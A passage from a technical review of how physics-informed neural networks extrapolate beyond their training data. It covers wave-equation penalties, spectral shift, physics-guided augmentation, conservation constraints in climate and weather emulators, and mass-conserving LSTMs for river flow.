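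The experiment does not show how much the boundary penalty contributed, because no run used the first-order penalty without it. The second-order penalty contains only pressure, so it does not constrain the predicted velocity. Davini and colleagues do not state the times at which they evaluated the wave penalties. They probably included times after 1, since they aimed to improve accuracy there and applied a penalty beyond the labels in their simpler paraboloid experiment.

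### Third derivatives outside the labelled square

The simpler experiment used the bowl-shaped function x² + y², with labels only where x and y lie between −1 and 1. Davini and colleagues' poster describes a penalty on third derivatives, which are all zero for this function, over the larger square from −2 to 2.

A one-dimensional version shows why this works. If the third derivative of a curve is zero everywhere, the curve must have the form a + bx + cx², and three labels determine a, b and c. Labels of 1, 0 and 1 at x = −1, 0 and 1 give x², so the curve must equal 4 at x = 2. In two dimensions, the quadratic has six coefficients, and labels inside the small square can determine all of them.

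The penalty has to cover the outer region. A curve that equals x² between −1 and 1 and x² + (|x| − 1)⁴ elsewhere fits every label. Its third derivative is zero throughout the labelled interval, so a penalty on the third derivative evaluated only there would be zero. But at x = 2 the curve equals 5 instead of 4. A penalty that extended to x = 2 would rule the curve out, because its third derivative is 24 there.

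Without such a penalty, the extension depends on the network's inductive bias. The networks in these experiments use the tanh function, which is almost flat for large positive or negative inputs. Units in the flat part are saturated and contribute little to the output's shape. Davini and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one penalised for variation in its second derivatives, a penalty that, again, only quadratic functions avoid entirely. The penalised network's first two layers were less saturated outside the labelled square. They suggest that the penalty shifts the network's capacity from the labelled region to the outer one, which would also explain the larger early errors for the wave. They suggest that a larger network might reduce this effect, but did not test one.

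### Why boundary conditions matter

The paraboloid penalty leaves six unknown numbers, whereas the wave equation leaves infinitely many possibilities unless something specifies what happens at the edges. Take a string of length L on which waves travel at speed c, and measure time t from the last labelled moment. Every solution is the sum of one shape moving right and another moving left. As long as no wave from an end has arrived, the displacement u is

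u(x, t) = ½[u₀(x − ct) + u₀(x + ct)] + (1/2c) ∫ w₀(s) ds, from x − ct to x + ct

where u₀ and w₀ are the displacement and velocity along the string at the last labelled moment. The formula needs the state of the string from x − ct to x + ct. That whole stretch lies on the string only if

ct ≤ x ≤ L − ct

On a graph of position against time, this region is a triangle. Its base is the whole string at t = 0, and its sides close in from the two ends at speed c until they meet at the midpoint at t = L/(2c). The last labelled state and the equation alone determine the solution inside the triangle, while the solution outside it also depends on what happens at the ends of the string.

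Suppose the string is 1 metre long, the wave speed is 1 metre per second and a short pulse is moving right at x = 0.8. It reaches the end after 0.2 seconds. If the end is fixed, the pulse returns upside down. If the end can slide freely, the pulse returns upright, and if the end absorbs waves, nothing returns. All three motions satisfy the wave equation exactly along the string, so an equation penalty is zero for each. A boundary penalty at later times can select the right one.

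In the square box, the corresponding region is a pyramid that narrows to a point at time 1.5 and fills one-sixth of the extrapolation region. In the other five-sixths, the solution depends on the walls. The labels show that the walls reflected sound before time 1, but the interior equations do not imply that they keep reflecting it. This may help explain why the second-order penalty failed, and it suggests that the boundary penalty was essential to the successful run, although the experiment did not measure its effect separately.

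Correct boundary values are not enough to make a network extrapolate well. In their Allen–Cahn test, Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues imposed the boundary conditions as hard constraints, so the boundary values were correct at every time. The standard network still extrapolated poorly, and adding collocation points at later times reduced its error only slightly. On two other equations, with the standard activation function, the added points reduced the error only from 0.15 to 0.13 for the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water, and from 0.09 to 0.08 for Burgers' equation.

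### When the penalty stops at the training window

The physical-law penalty in a physics-informed network often covers only the training period. *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong, 2023) investigated when these networks can extrapolate beyond it. For most equations in the study, the networks trained on times 0 to 0.5 and were tested on times 0.5 to 1. They fitted the training period well, so their failures to extrapolate are separate from the difficulty some networks have in fitting that period.

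The predictions stayed close to the true solution up to time 1 on a diffusion–reaction equation, but became much worse on the Burgers and Allen–Cahn equations. Once a network fitted the training window, adding layers, units, collocation points or training time made little difference to its extrapolation error.

Earlier researchers had suspected high frequencies. Adding together sine waves of different frequencies can reproduce almost any curve, and the list of their amplitudes is the curve's Fourier spectrum. Neural networks tend to learn low frequencies more easily, so fine detail might be what they lose outside the training window. Fesser and colleagues tested this with the solution

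u(x, t) = e⁻ᵗ [sin x + (sin 2x)/2 + … + (sin Kx)/K]

Increasing K adds higher frequencies, but all the components shrink at the same rate. The networks extrapolated well for a range of K. On Burgers' equation, where they failed, most of the error was in the low frequencies.

The failures instead occurred when the relative sizes of the components changed over time, which Fesser and colleagues call a spectral shift. To measure it, they divide each spectrum by its total so that the amplitudes become shares. They then add up the shares from the lowest frequency to obtain a running total F, and define the distance between two moments as

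W = Σ |F₁ − F₂|, summed over frequencies

Suppose that three frequencies have shares of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 at one moment and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at another. The running totals are first 0.8, 1 and 1, then 0.5, 0.8 and 1, so the distance W is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.5. If every amplitude had instead halved between the two moments, the shares would be unchanged and the distance would be zero.

The full measure, the Weighted Wasserstein–Fourier distance, compares every moment s in the training window with every moment t in the extrapolation period:

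WWF = Σ Σ (T + s − t) W(s, t)

Here T is the final time, so pairs of moments that are closer together count for more.

Extrapolation errors increased with the size of the spectral shift across 50 versions of Burgers' equation with different viscosities and 50 versions of the Allen–Cahn equation. The pattern also held for more complex equations. Relative errors were 0.006 to 0.013 for a three-dimensional fluid flow with no spectral shift. For a nonlinear Schrödinger equation with a clear shift, the maximum relative errors were 0.94 and 4.27 for the two parts of the solution.

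The distance is more useful for explaining failures than for anticipating them, because calculating it requires the true solution at later times. It also ignores position, so a wave that travels around a ring without changing shape has a distance of zero, even though a network must still learn where the wave goes. Reflected waves often do have spectral shifts. For example, two standing waves on a string with fixed ends can start with equal amplitudes, and a moment later one may be flat while the other is at full height.

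How well a model extrapolates depends on the solution as well as the type of equation. Fesser and colleagues added a source term to their diffusion–reaction equation that made all the solution's components shrink at the same rate. In ordinary heat diffusion, fine detail fades faster, so the spectrum shifts towards low frequencies. *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework* (2026) finds that, in this case, the error grows differently forwards and backwards in time. The temperature profile becomes simpler as time moves forwards, but a model predicting backwards has to reconstruct detail that diffusion has almost erased, and any small error in that detail grows.

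Knowing a system's steady state can partly replace a penalty applied at later times. *Enhancing neural network extrapolation in thermo-fluid systems using steady-state solutions* (2026) builds the known steady state into the network's output, and the network learns how the system approaches it. For flow in a box with a sliding lid, a network trained up to time 0.5 had errors of about 0.05 to 0.07 at time 1.5, while the flow had changed by 0.15 to 0.19. The method cannot help with sound in a perfectly reflecting box, which has no steady state.

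### Transfer from related equations

Fesser and colleagues also tried transfer learning, in which a model reuses what it learned on one task for another. They trained a network on Burgers' equation at three viscosities. They then froze every layer except the last and retrained that layer on a fourth viscosity, using only the first half of the time range. They did the same for other families of equations. The table gives the relative error in the second half of the time range, averaged over 15 runs.

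| Target equation | No transfer | Source equations cover first half | Source equations cover whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.383 | 0.189 | 0.072 |
| Schrödinger, real part | 0.944 | 0.630 | 0.423 |
| Schrödinger, imaginary part | 4.276 | 2.963 | 2.074 |
| Diffusion–reaction | 0.038 | 0.051 | 0.043 |

Fesser and colleagues report that transfer cut the extrapolation error by up to 82%. This was on Burgers' equation with source equations covering the whole range, so training had already applied penalties at the later times, though for other viscosities. When the source equations also stopped halfway, the reduction was 51%, which better indicates what transfer can do without any penalty in the later period. Transfer did not help on the diffusion–reaction equation, which has no spectral shift, and it worsened the fit inside the training window on Burgers' equation.

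### Applying the equations to each new case

A modeller who knows the equations for a new case can also apply them after the main training. Wei, Ooi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers*, with a method called NOVA. The early layers learn from solved examples, but NOVA calculates the last layer afresh for each new case from that case's equation, boundary conditions and initial state.

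The output is a weighted sum of patterns produced by the earlier layers, so for a linear equation the residuals are linear in the last layer's weights θ. Finding the best weights is then a least-squares problem:

minimise |Aθ − b|² + μ|θ|²

Each row of Aθ − b is the residual of the equation, a boundary condition or the initial condition at one point, and μ discourages very large weights. The problem has an exact solution,

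θ = (AᵀA + μI)⁻¹ Aᵀb

so this step needs no labels and no gradual training. For a nonlinear equation, NOVA solves the problem repeatedly, inserting its latest estimate into the nonlinear terms. When the system changes over time, it repeats the calculation at each time step.

One test used a diffusion–reaction system in which two chemicals form patterns. The 900 training cases started from random noise, while the out-of-distribution test cases started from regular geometric shapes. The comparison included two standard data-driven models, the Fourier neural operator and the U-Net.

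| Model | Error, random starts | Error, geometric starts |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator | 0.0081 | 0.79 |
| U-Net | 0.061 | 0.35 |
| NOVA's network trained only on data | 0.052 | 0.31 |
| NOVA | 0.0029 | 0.0046 |

Across all the shifted tests, NOVA's errors were on average 99 times smaller than those of the data-driven models. Those models were not given the equations, so the comparison partly reflects a difference in information. The third and fourth rows use the same architecture, so comparing them isolates the physics step better. On geometric starts, calculating the last layer from the equations reduced the error 67-fold.

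Wei and colleagues chose that architecture from 200 candidates, ranked by their accuracy after the physics step. The search mattered less than that step, because even a candidate with a median training loss reached an error of 0.0060 on geometric starts once its last layer was computed from the equations.

The advantage was smaller for fluid flowing through channels. After training on 45 layouts with one to three inlets, NOVA had an error of 0.095 on layouts with four inlets, compared with 0.51 for a data-driven network. NOVA's error was about twice as large as on familiar layouts. In all these tests, the reference solutions satisfied the same equations that NOVA used, so the results do not show how it would perform if its equations were misspecified.

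### Physics-guided augmentation

Physical knowledge can also enter a model through its training examples. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Dynamics through Physics-Guided Augmentation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes SPARK, a method whose loss contains no physical-law penalty. SPARK first learns a dictionary of typical states from observations combined with physical parameters such as viscosity. It then blends similar entries to create extra training examples, and a second network learns to predict motion from the enlarged set.

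The table compares SPARK with the neural manifold operator, a strong data-driven model. The values are mean squared errors.

| Data | SPARK, familiar | SPARK, shifted | Manifold operator, familiar | Manifold operator, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional fluid | 0.0714 | 0.0772 | 0.1021 | 0.1032 |
| Reaction and diffusion in three dimensions | 0.0102 | 0.0116 | 0.0129 | 0.0168 |
| Historical weather | 0.0327 | 0.0344 | 0.0432 | 0.0563 |

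On the weather data, where the shifted test used variables absent from training, SPARK's error rose by 5% and the other model's by 30%. The fluid test is less informative about extrapolation because lowering an already low viscosity may hardly change the flow. Training covered viscosities from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁸, testing used 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁰, and the manifold operator's error rose by only 1%.

SPARK also uses a different prediction network, so the table does not isolate the effect of augmentation. Xu and colleagues made a better comparison by adding SPARK to three existing forecasting models, which they pretrained on historical weather and then adjusted using 20% of a dataset of storm images. The errors, multiplied by 100, fell from 0.58 to 0.27, from 0.36 to 0.26 and from 0.25 to 0.22. These results support using SPARK when data are scarce, but they do not separate the effect of the physical parameters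 from that of its other parts.

Blending examples does not guarantee that the new ones obey a physical law. The average of two solutions of the wave equation is another solution, because the equation is linear. For Burgers' equation, the average of two solutions a and b leaves a residual of

−¼(a − b)(∂a/∂x − ∂b/∂x)

which is generally not zero. SPARK blends learned codes instead of the flows themselves, so this formula does not apply to it directly, but its training does not check the new examples against an equation either.

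## Cloud processes: conservation laws in a warmer climate

A conservation law for a column of air contains much less information than a wave equation, because it fixes a total but not how that total is divided among its parts. Clouds are a good test of how much such laws help a model extrapolate, because climate scientists need predictions for a warmer climate than the one in their data.

### What a cloud emulator predicts

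Climate models that simulate a century divide the atmosphere into columns at least about 25 km wide, but the air motions that make clouds range from about 100 metres to 10 km. Simulating these motions directly takes far more computing time. A cloud emulator is a network that learns from a short, detailed simulation and then replaces it inside a coarse climate model. It takes the state of one column, such as its temperature and humidity at 30 heights, and predicts how quickly clouds and radiation warm, cool, moisten or dry each layer.

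An emulator that creates a little energy at every step can spoil a long simulation. Beucler, Rasp and colleagues (2019) note in *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling* that carbon dioxide alters the energy balance in realistic climate simulations by only around 1 watt per square metre. The air above one square metre weighs about 10 tonnes, and a spurious gain of 1 watt would warm it by about 3 °C in a year if none of the heat escaped.

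Beucler and colleagues trained emulators with 304 inputs and 218 outputs on three months of simulated weather, on a planet covered by ocean. Four conservation laws connect the inputs and outputs:

- The column's energy changes only through heat, radiation and water that cross its top or bottom.
- Its vapour, liquid water and ice together change by evaporation minus precipitation.
- The longwave (heat) radiation leaving the top, minus the net amount entering from the surface, equals the heat that the air loses by longwave radiation.
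- The sunlight entering the top, minus the sunlight that the surface absorbs, equals the heat that the air gains from sunlight.

Each law is linear, so its residual is a weighted sum of inputs and outputs.

### Training in one climate and testing in another

The loss in this study has a weight α between 0 and 1:

loss = (1 − α)E + αP

Dividing the loss by 1 − α gives E + λP, where λ = α/(1 − α) and P is the mean squared residual of the four laws. The two values of α tested, 0.01 and 0.5, correspond to λ of about 0.01 and exactly 1. The network with hard constraints predicts 214 outputs directly and calculates the other four from the laws.

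Beucler and colleagues tested each network in the climate it was trained on and again with the planet's surface 4 °C warmer everywhere. The table gives mean squared errors and mean squared residuals, both in W²/m⁴.

| Model | Error, same climate | Error, 4 °C warmer | Violation, same climate | Violation, 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 295 | 747 | 28 | 265 |
| Network, no constraint | 156 | 633 | 458 | 300,000 |
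| Soft constraint, α = 0.01 | 154 | 471 | 125 | 2,000 |
| Soft constraint, α = 0.5 | 177 | 496 | 5.0 | 470 |
| Hard constraint | 169 | 567 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

A penalty weight of 0.01 gave the lowest error in both climates. Its error was 26% lower than the unconstrained network's in the warmer climate, but only 1% lower in the original climate. The 1% difference may be due to chance, because the study doesn't report how much results varied between repeated training runs.

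The heavier weight increased the error by 13% in the original climate but reduced it by 22% in the warmer one. A modeller who compared only these two networks, and only in the original climate, would have chosen the unconstrained one and had larger errors in the warmer climate.

The network with the hard constraint violated the conservation laws only by rounding error, yet its error in the warmer climate was only 10% below the unconstrained network's. *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2021) later reported a likely reason. The outputs that its network calculated from the laws had systematically larger errors than the others. For example, if the heating of the lowest layer is set to whatever balances the energy budget, it takes on the errors in every other term. Giving these outputs more weight in the data error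 reduces these errors, but too much weight makes the other outputs worse.

Even with penalties, violations grew 16-fold in the warmer climate at α = 0.01 and 94-fold at α = 0.5. Training had applied the penalty only to columns from the original climate. Columns from the warmer climate could have served as collocation points, but the experiment did not include this. For the unconstrained network, the standard deviation of the violation was about three times its mean, so a minority of columns with very large imbalances probably accounts for much of the 300,000.

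The linear regression violated the conservation laws less than the unconstrained network did in both climates, but it had the largest error. An exact least-squares fit to data that obey a linear law also obeys that law, even if it predicts the individual outputs poorly.

### How violation and error are related

The 2021 study repeated the comparison in a single climate with 42 million training samples and a systematic search for good network settings. The error was 149 without a constraint, 151 with a weight of 0.01 and 152 with a hard constraint. The small weight therefore no longer had an advantage in error in the original climate, but it still cut the mean violation from 90 to 38. At α = 0.99 (λ = 99), the violation fell to 3 but the error rose to about 380, above the linear regression's 290.

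Beucler and colleagues derived an identity that shows why fewer violations need not mean smaller errors. Let eₖ be the error in output k, and let cₖ be that output's coefficient in the law. If the true values satisfy the law exactly, the residual r comes only from the errors:

r = Σ cₖeₖ

Squaring both sides gives

r² = Σ cₖ²eₖ² + Σ cₖcₗeₖeₗ, where the second sum covers all pairs with k ≠ l

The first sum is a weighted total of the squared errors and is never negative. The second is a cross-term, which is negative when errors offset one another. In the water tank example, the inflow is 10, the true outflow is 8 and the true storage change is 2.

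| Predicted outflow and storage | Errors | Squared violation r² | Squared errors | Cross-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | −2 and 4 | 4 | 20 | −16 |
| 5 and 5 | −3 and 3 | 0 | 18 | −18 |
| 8.1 and 2.1 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With a hard constraint, r is zero, so the cross-term must cancel the squared errors exactly, whether they are large or small. A large residual, however, requires a large error in at least one output. The unconstrained emulator's violations in the warmer climate were therefore a reliable sign of output errors, and a penalty had something to correct.

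The cloud results fit this account. Constrained networks were better at predicting the total heating and moistening term in the energy law. They were not consistently better at predicting its separate parts or rainfall, which is hard to determine from the state of a column.

### The directions that four laws leave free

Beucler and colleagues also state in the 2021 study that obeying conservation laws does not guarantee good predictions far outside the training data. This is consistent with the 26% improvement of 2019 because the two findings concern different regions. On a planet 4 °C warmer, only the tropics become warmer than anything in the training data, while temperatures at cooler latitudes stay within its range.

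Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection*, looked at the tropics separately. Networks with no constraint, with a soft constraint and with a hard constraint all failed there in the warmer climate, with errors that included moistening rates about five times too large.

The failure occurs partly because the laws leave most of the output unconstrained. A column has 218 outputs and four independent laws, so the outputs can change in 214 independent directions without altering any residual. For example, a network could put 50 W/m² of heating near the ground when it belongs 10 km up. The column's total energy would be correct, but the air would become far too unstable, since warm air near the ground tends to rise.

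If a network's errors were equally large in all 218 directions, removing the errors in the four constrained directions would reduce the mean squared error by 4/218, or 1.8%. The actual reduction at α = 0.01 was 26%. Much of the unconstrained network's extra error may have been in the constrained directions, as its huge violations suggest, or the penalty may have changed what the network learned about the other outputs. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

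### Inputs that look familiar in a warmer climate

Physical knowledge can instead be used to choose inputs whose values in a warm climate resemble those in the training data. Warmer air can hold more water vapour. By a standard formula, the maximum vapour pressure is about 34 hPa at 26 °C and 42 hPa at 30 °C, an increase of 26%. A network that takes the amount of vapour as an input will therefore receive values unlike those in its training data after warming. Relative humidity, which is the amount of vapour divided by the maximum, stays mostly between 0 and 1 in any climate.

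Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, rescaled three inputs in this spirit:

- They replaced the amount of water vapour with relative humidity.
- They replaced temperature with the buoyancy of a parcel of air rising from near the surface, which measures how readily storms form.
- They divided the heat that evaporation carries from the surface by how far the air just above is from saturation.

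None of these changes adds a penalty or enforces a conservation law. The networks were trained on an ocean planet 4 °C colder than the reference climate and tested on one 4 °C warmer than the reference, a difference of 8 °C. The table gives mean squared errors in W²/m⁴.

| Model | Inputs | Training climate | 8 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Original | 288 | 759 |
| Linear regression | Rescaled | 295 | 671 |
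| Neural network | Original | 172 | 2,167 |
| Neural network | Rescaled | 169 | 422 |

Rescaling reduced the network's error in the warm climate by 81%. A network trained on the warm climate with the original inputs had an error of about 360 there, so rescaling removed most of the avoidable error. The temperature jump and some of the outputs differ from those of the 2019 study, so the 422 here is not directly comparable with the 471 in that study.

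Relative humidity brought most of the improvement, cutting the error in the warm tropics by a factor of 5 to 10. Longer training in the cold climate made the warm predictions worse with the original inputs but generally better with the rescaled ones.

Rescaling was much less reliable when the planet's surface also changed. For networks trained on the warm ocean planet and tested on a planet with continents, rescaling the inputs reduced the error from 1,354 to 1,241. For networks trained on a cold planet with continents and tested on a cold ocean planet, it raised the error from 247 to 312. The rescaled inputs compensate for changes in temperature and have no special connection to the difference between land and sea.

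In *CERA*, Liu and O'Gorman (2025) train a network to learn such a representation instead of designing one by hand. The network encodes columns from both climates, and an extra loss term penalizes the distance between the two sets of codes. This term uses warm inputs without their labels, much as an equation penalty uses collocation points, but it does not express a physical law. The table gives R², the share of the variation that a model explains, averaged over the outputs.

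| Inputs | R², training climate | R², 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Learned representation | 0.75 | 0.53 |

The learned representation performed best on average, but the hand-designed inputs gave more consistent results across five random starts. The learned method also needs warm-climate inputs in advance, which in practice would come from another climate model.

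### Temperature and humidity forecasts

Based on the count of free directions, laws should help more when there are fewer outputs. *Physics-constrained deep learning postprocessing of temperature and humidity* (Zanetta, Nerini and colleagues, 2022) tests such a case by correcting weather forecasts at 131 stations in Switzerland. Its networks predict five quantities: temperature, dew point (the temperature at which the air would become saturated), pressure, relative humidity and the ratio of water vapour to dry air. Two equations connect these quantities, leaving three free directions.

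One of the equations gives relative humidity from temperature T and dew point D, both in °C:

relative humidity = 100 × exp[17.368D/(238.83 + D) − 17.368T/(238.83 + T)]

These constants apply above freezing. A temperature of 30 °C and a dew point of 20 °C imply a relative humidity of 55%, so a humidity forecast of 70% would contradict those two values.

The table gives the mean absolute errors on ordinary test data.

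| Network | Temperature (°C) | Relative humidity (percentage points) | Water vapour ratio (g/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.355 | 8.737 | 0.550 |
| Soft constraint | 1.343 | 8.722 | 0.539 |
| Hard constraint | 1.340 | 8.677 | 0.547 |
| Equations applied only after training | 1.356 | 8.911 | 0.551 |

Accuracy hardly differed, so the main benefit of the constraints was physical consistency. The soft constraint reduced violations but still allowed some relative humidities above 100%, while the hard constraint prevented them. Applying the equations only after training performed slightly worse, because the network never learned from its errors in the two calculated quantities. Zanetta and colleagues used a penalty weight α of 0.995 and found almost no loss of accuracy up to that value.

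To test extrapolation, they removed June, July and August from the training data and tested the networks on those months. Errors grew as temperatures became more extreme, and neither kind of constraint made a noticeable difference, because a wrong forecast can still satisfy the equation. For example, a forecast of 27 °C with a dew point of 17 °C and a relative humidity of 54% satisfies it perfectly, even if the true temperature is 30 °C. Two laws for five outputs is a much larger share than four for 218, but the laws still left the temperature free to vary, and that was the output that mattered on a hot day.

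### Conservation in AI weather and climate models

Models that predict the whole atmosphere step by step have the same problem on a larger scale. *WIND* (2026) observes that most AI weather models still do not enforce conservation laws. One reason is that they usually train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. ERA5 is made by repeatedly adjusting a physical simulation to match observations, and these adjustments can add or remove mass and energy. An exact conservation law therefore does not quite fit the data, even though it holds in the atmosphere. River models face a similar conflict when rain gauges are biased.

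Enforcing conservation laws can nevertheless improve ordinary forecasts. *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (2025) added corrections for dry air, water and energy to FuXi, an AI weather model. Rainfall forecasts improved most, with skill rising by 5 to 7%. The unconstrained model predicted drizzle too often, and balancing the water budget reduced this. The corrections did not restore the fine detail missing from the model's winds and temperatures.

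These corrections are hard constraints on global totals. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators*, give the formula for one that rescales precipitation everywhere by the same factor:

P′ = P × (⟨E⟩ − ⟨ΔW⟩/Δt) / ⟨P⟩

Here P is predicted precipitation, E is evaporation, ΔW is the change in the atmosphere's water content over a time step Δt, and angle brackets mean a global average. After the correction, water that evaporates either falls again or stays in the air.

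The formula gives the right rainfall only if the other predictions are right. Suppose that evaporation is 3 mm a day and the water content should be steady, but the model predicts that it increases by 1 mm a day. The correction then balances the budget by reducing an accurate rainfall prediction of 3 mm a day to 2 mm a day.

An error of this kind occurred in ACE2-SOM, an AI climate model coupled to a simple ocean, when Clark, Arcomano and colleagues suddenly quadrupled its carbon dioxide (*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, 2026). The predicted water content rose much too quickly, and the correction cut global rainfall by almost 1 mm a day, about ten times the drop in the physical model that ACE2-SOM imitates.

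Mahesh and colleagues studied the same sudden change in an earlier version of ACE. More carbon dioxide slows the loss of heat from the atmosphere, so rainfall should decrease slightly within weeks. They made one network conserve water by rescaling precipitation and another by rescaling evaporation. Rainfall still changed by the wrong amount in both, and in the wrong direction in the second. The response became accurate only after they changed the architecture so that rainfall in each column depended on the air in and around it instead of the whole globe.

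Clark and colleagues compared the effects of an energy constraint and more varied training data. In the older training simulations, carbon dioxide and sea temperature rose together, so a network trained on them could not separate the two effects. One earlier model predicted that the land would cool when the sea was 4 °C warmer and carbon dioxide was unchanged. In the new simulations, the sea warmed steadily while carbon dioxide changed at random every 30 days. Clark and colleagues trained networks with and without these simulations, and with and without energy conservation, using two random starts for each combination. All eight networks conserved dry air and water.

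The energy constraint adds one temperature correction δT to the whole atmosphere after every six-hour step:

δT = [Δt(F + H) − ΔU] / C

F is the net flow of energy into the atmosphere, ΔU is the predicted change in the atmosphere's energy, and C is its heat capacity. An imbalance of 10 W/m² over six hours requires a correction of about 0.02 °C. H is the heating in the physical model that its known energy flows do not explain, and equals 1.13 W/m². Leaving out H would have imposed a balance that the training data do not satisfy.

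| Test | Effect of energy conservation | Effect of the new simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Sea 4 °C warmer | No consistent difference | Needed for an accurate response; error of the main model 0.22 °C |
| Carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled | Slowed an unrealistically fast response when the new data were absent, but not enough | Needed for the correct speed; energy then nearly balanced even without the constraint |

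Clark and colleagues conclude that the new data made the "overwhelming difference" for these tests. The constraint can correct the total energy, but it relies on the network's estimate of F and spreads the correction evenly over the globe. It did not reduce accuracy, though two random starts are too few to detect a small improvement. Clark and colleagues kept it because it makes the model's energy budget easier to interpret.

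Physical penalties can also work alongside an existing scheme. *Beyond the Training Data* (2025) tested a climate model in which a network handles clouds when its confidence is high and a conventional scheme takes a larger share when it is low. The average energy imbalance was 26 W/m² for the network alone, 1.0 W/m² for the mixture and 0.003 W/m² for the conventional scheme. The network supplied about 67% of the mixture on average, so mixing alone would probably have left a much larger imbalance. The paper attributes part of the reduction to penalty terms in the training loss.

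Conservation matters most in long simulations. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, a review, reports that century-long simulations led developers to build exact conservation of dry air and water into ACE2. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) proposes tracking the totals of dry air, water and energy as a forecast proceeds. A steady trend in total dry air is a clear error, but total water can legitimately change through evaporation and rain.

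However, conserving totals does not ensure stability. Clark and colleagues ran their main model, with all its constraints, for 1,000 years in each of four climates. Three runs remained stable. In the fourth, the water in the stratosphere, the dry layer above most weather, fell almost to zero in year 506, and the air near the surface then warmed by 1.6 °C in about eight years. The stratosphere holds so little of the atmosphere's water that a global water budget hardly constrains the amount there.

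## River flow: mass conservation, measurement error and limits on evaporation

A river basin is the land that drains to one point on a river. Its water budget obeys an exact conservation law, but scientists usually measure only two of the terms: the rain and snow that fall on the basin, and the flow past a gauge at its outlet. The full balance over any period is

P = Q + E + G + ΔS

where P is precipitation, Q is river flow and E is evaporation, including the water that plants release. G is water that leaves underground or through pipes and canals, and ΔS is the change in water stored as snow, soil moisture and groundwater. Hydrologists express each term as a depth spread over the basin, so 1 mm over 100 km² is 100,000 cubic metres.

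Suppose that 1,000 mm of precipitation falls in a year, 600 mm evaporates, 400 mm flows out and the amount of stored water doesn't change. If the rainfall record is 10% too high, a model that conserves mass has to account for 1,100 mm. With the correct evaporation, it must predict a flow of 500 mm, which is 25% too high. Unlike a misspecified law, mass conservation is true, and the prediction is wrong because of the error in the rainfall record.

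### How the MC-LSTM tracks water

Many of the most accurate models of river flow are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which are recurrent networks that store information in memory cells. Gates, which are multipliers between 0 and 1, control what enters and leaves the cells. In the river studies, an LSTM reads a year of daily weather and fixed facts about the basin, such as its slope and soil, and predicts the flow on the last day. The numbers in its cells have no physical units, so nothing prevents it from predicting more water than fell.

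Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, turned the cells into stores of water. Let c be the list of amounts in the cells and x the day's precipitation. The mass-conserving LSTM calculates

m = Rc + ix

h = o × m

c′ = (1 − o) × m

R is a table of fractions that moves water between cells, i is a list of fractions that divides the new precipitation among them, and o is the share of each cell's water that leaves that day. The network learns to choose these fractions from the weather, the basin's characteristics and the current stores. Each column of R adds up to 1, and so does i, so the total in m equals the total in c plus x. Each cell's water then either leaves, as h, or stays, as c′. Therefore

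water stored after = water stored before + precipitation − water leaving

whatever the network's parameters are.

Suppose three cells hold 10, 20 and 0 mm on a day with 6 mm of rain. R moves 2 mm from the second cell to the first, and i divides the rain into 3, 2 and 1 mm, so the cells now hold 15, 20 and 1 mm. If 20%, 5% and 100% of these amounts leave, the outflows are 3, 1 and 1 mm, and 31 mm remains. The 5 mm that leaves and the 31 mm that remains add up to the initial 30 mm plus the 6 mm of rain.

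Water also leaves a basin by routes other than river flow, so the hydrological version reserves one cell for unobserved losses. The predicted flow excludes this cell's output. If the third cell has this role, the predicted flow is 4 mm, and the remaining 1 mm leaves the basin as an unobserved loss.

The MC-LSTM enforces mass conservation as a hard constraint, so it has no penalty weight. Experiments with it show the effect of fully enforcing one law, but they do not directly test a penalty.

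The loss cell makes the constraint one-sided in practice. If the rainfall record is too high, the network can send the excess to the loss cell and still predict the right flow. If the record is too low, or water enters through unmeasured springs, the network cannot add the missing water. Over a long period, it cannot release more water than the record contains plus what it had already stored.

### Exact sums as a test of extrapolation

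Hoedt and colleagues also tested the design on a task with no measurement error. They trained networks to add the two marked numbers in a list of 100 numbers between 0 and 0.5. They then tested the networks after changing the length of the list, the size of the numbers or how many were marked. The table gives mean squared errors.

| Task | MC-LSTM | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.004 | 0.008 |
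| 2 marked among 1,000 numbers | 0.009 | 0.727 |
| Numbers up to 5 | 0.8 | 21.4 |
| 20 marked among 100 numbers | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| 10 marked among 500 numbers up to 2.5 | 4.0 | 54.6 |

The two networks had similar errors on the training task, but the LSTM's error was about 80 times larger on the longer lists. Numbers ten times as large multiply the squared error by 100 at the same relative accuracy, so most of the increase in the MC-LSTM's error in the third row comes from the change of scale. Conservation helped extrapolation greatly here, but the inputs were exact and the conserved total was the answer. In a river basin, the inputs are uncertain and only part of the conserved total reaches the gauge.

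### Floods rarer than any in training

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall-runoff predictions of extreme events*, tested extrapolation to large floods in 498 basins in the United States. They trained the networks only on years whose largest flood had a return period of five years or less, where a five-year flood is one that a river has a 20% chance of exceeding each year. They tested the networks on years with larger floods, and left at least a year between training and test years so that the year-long inputs did not overlap.

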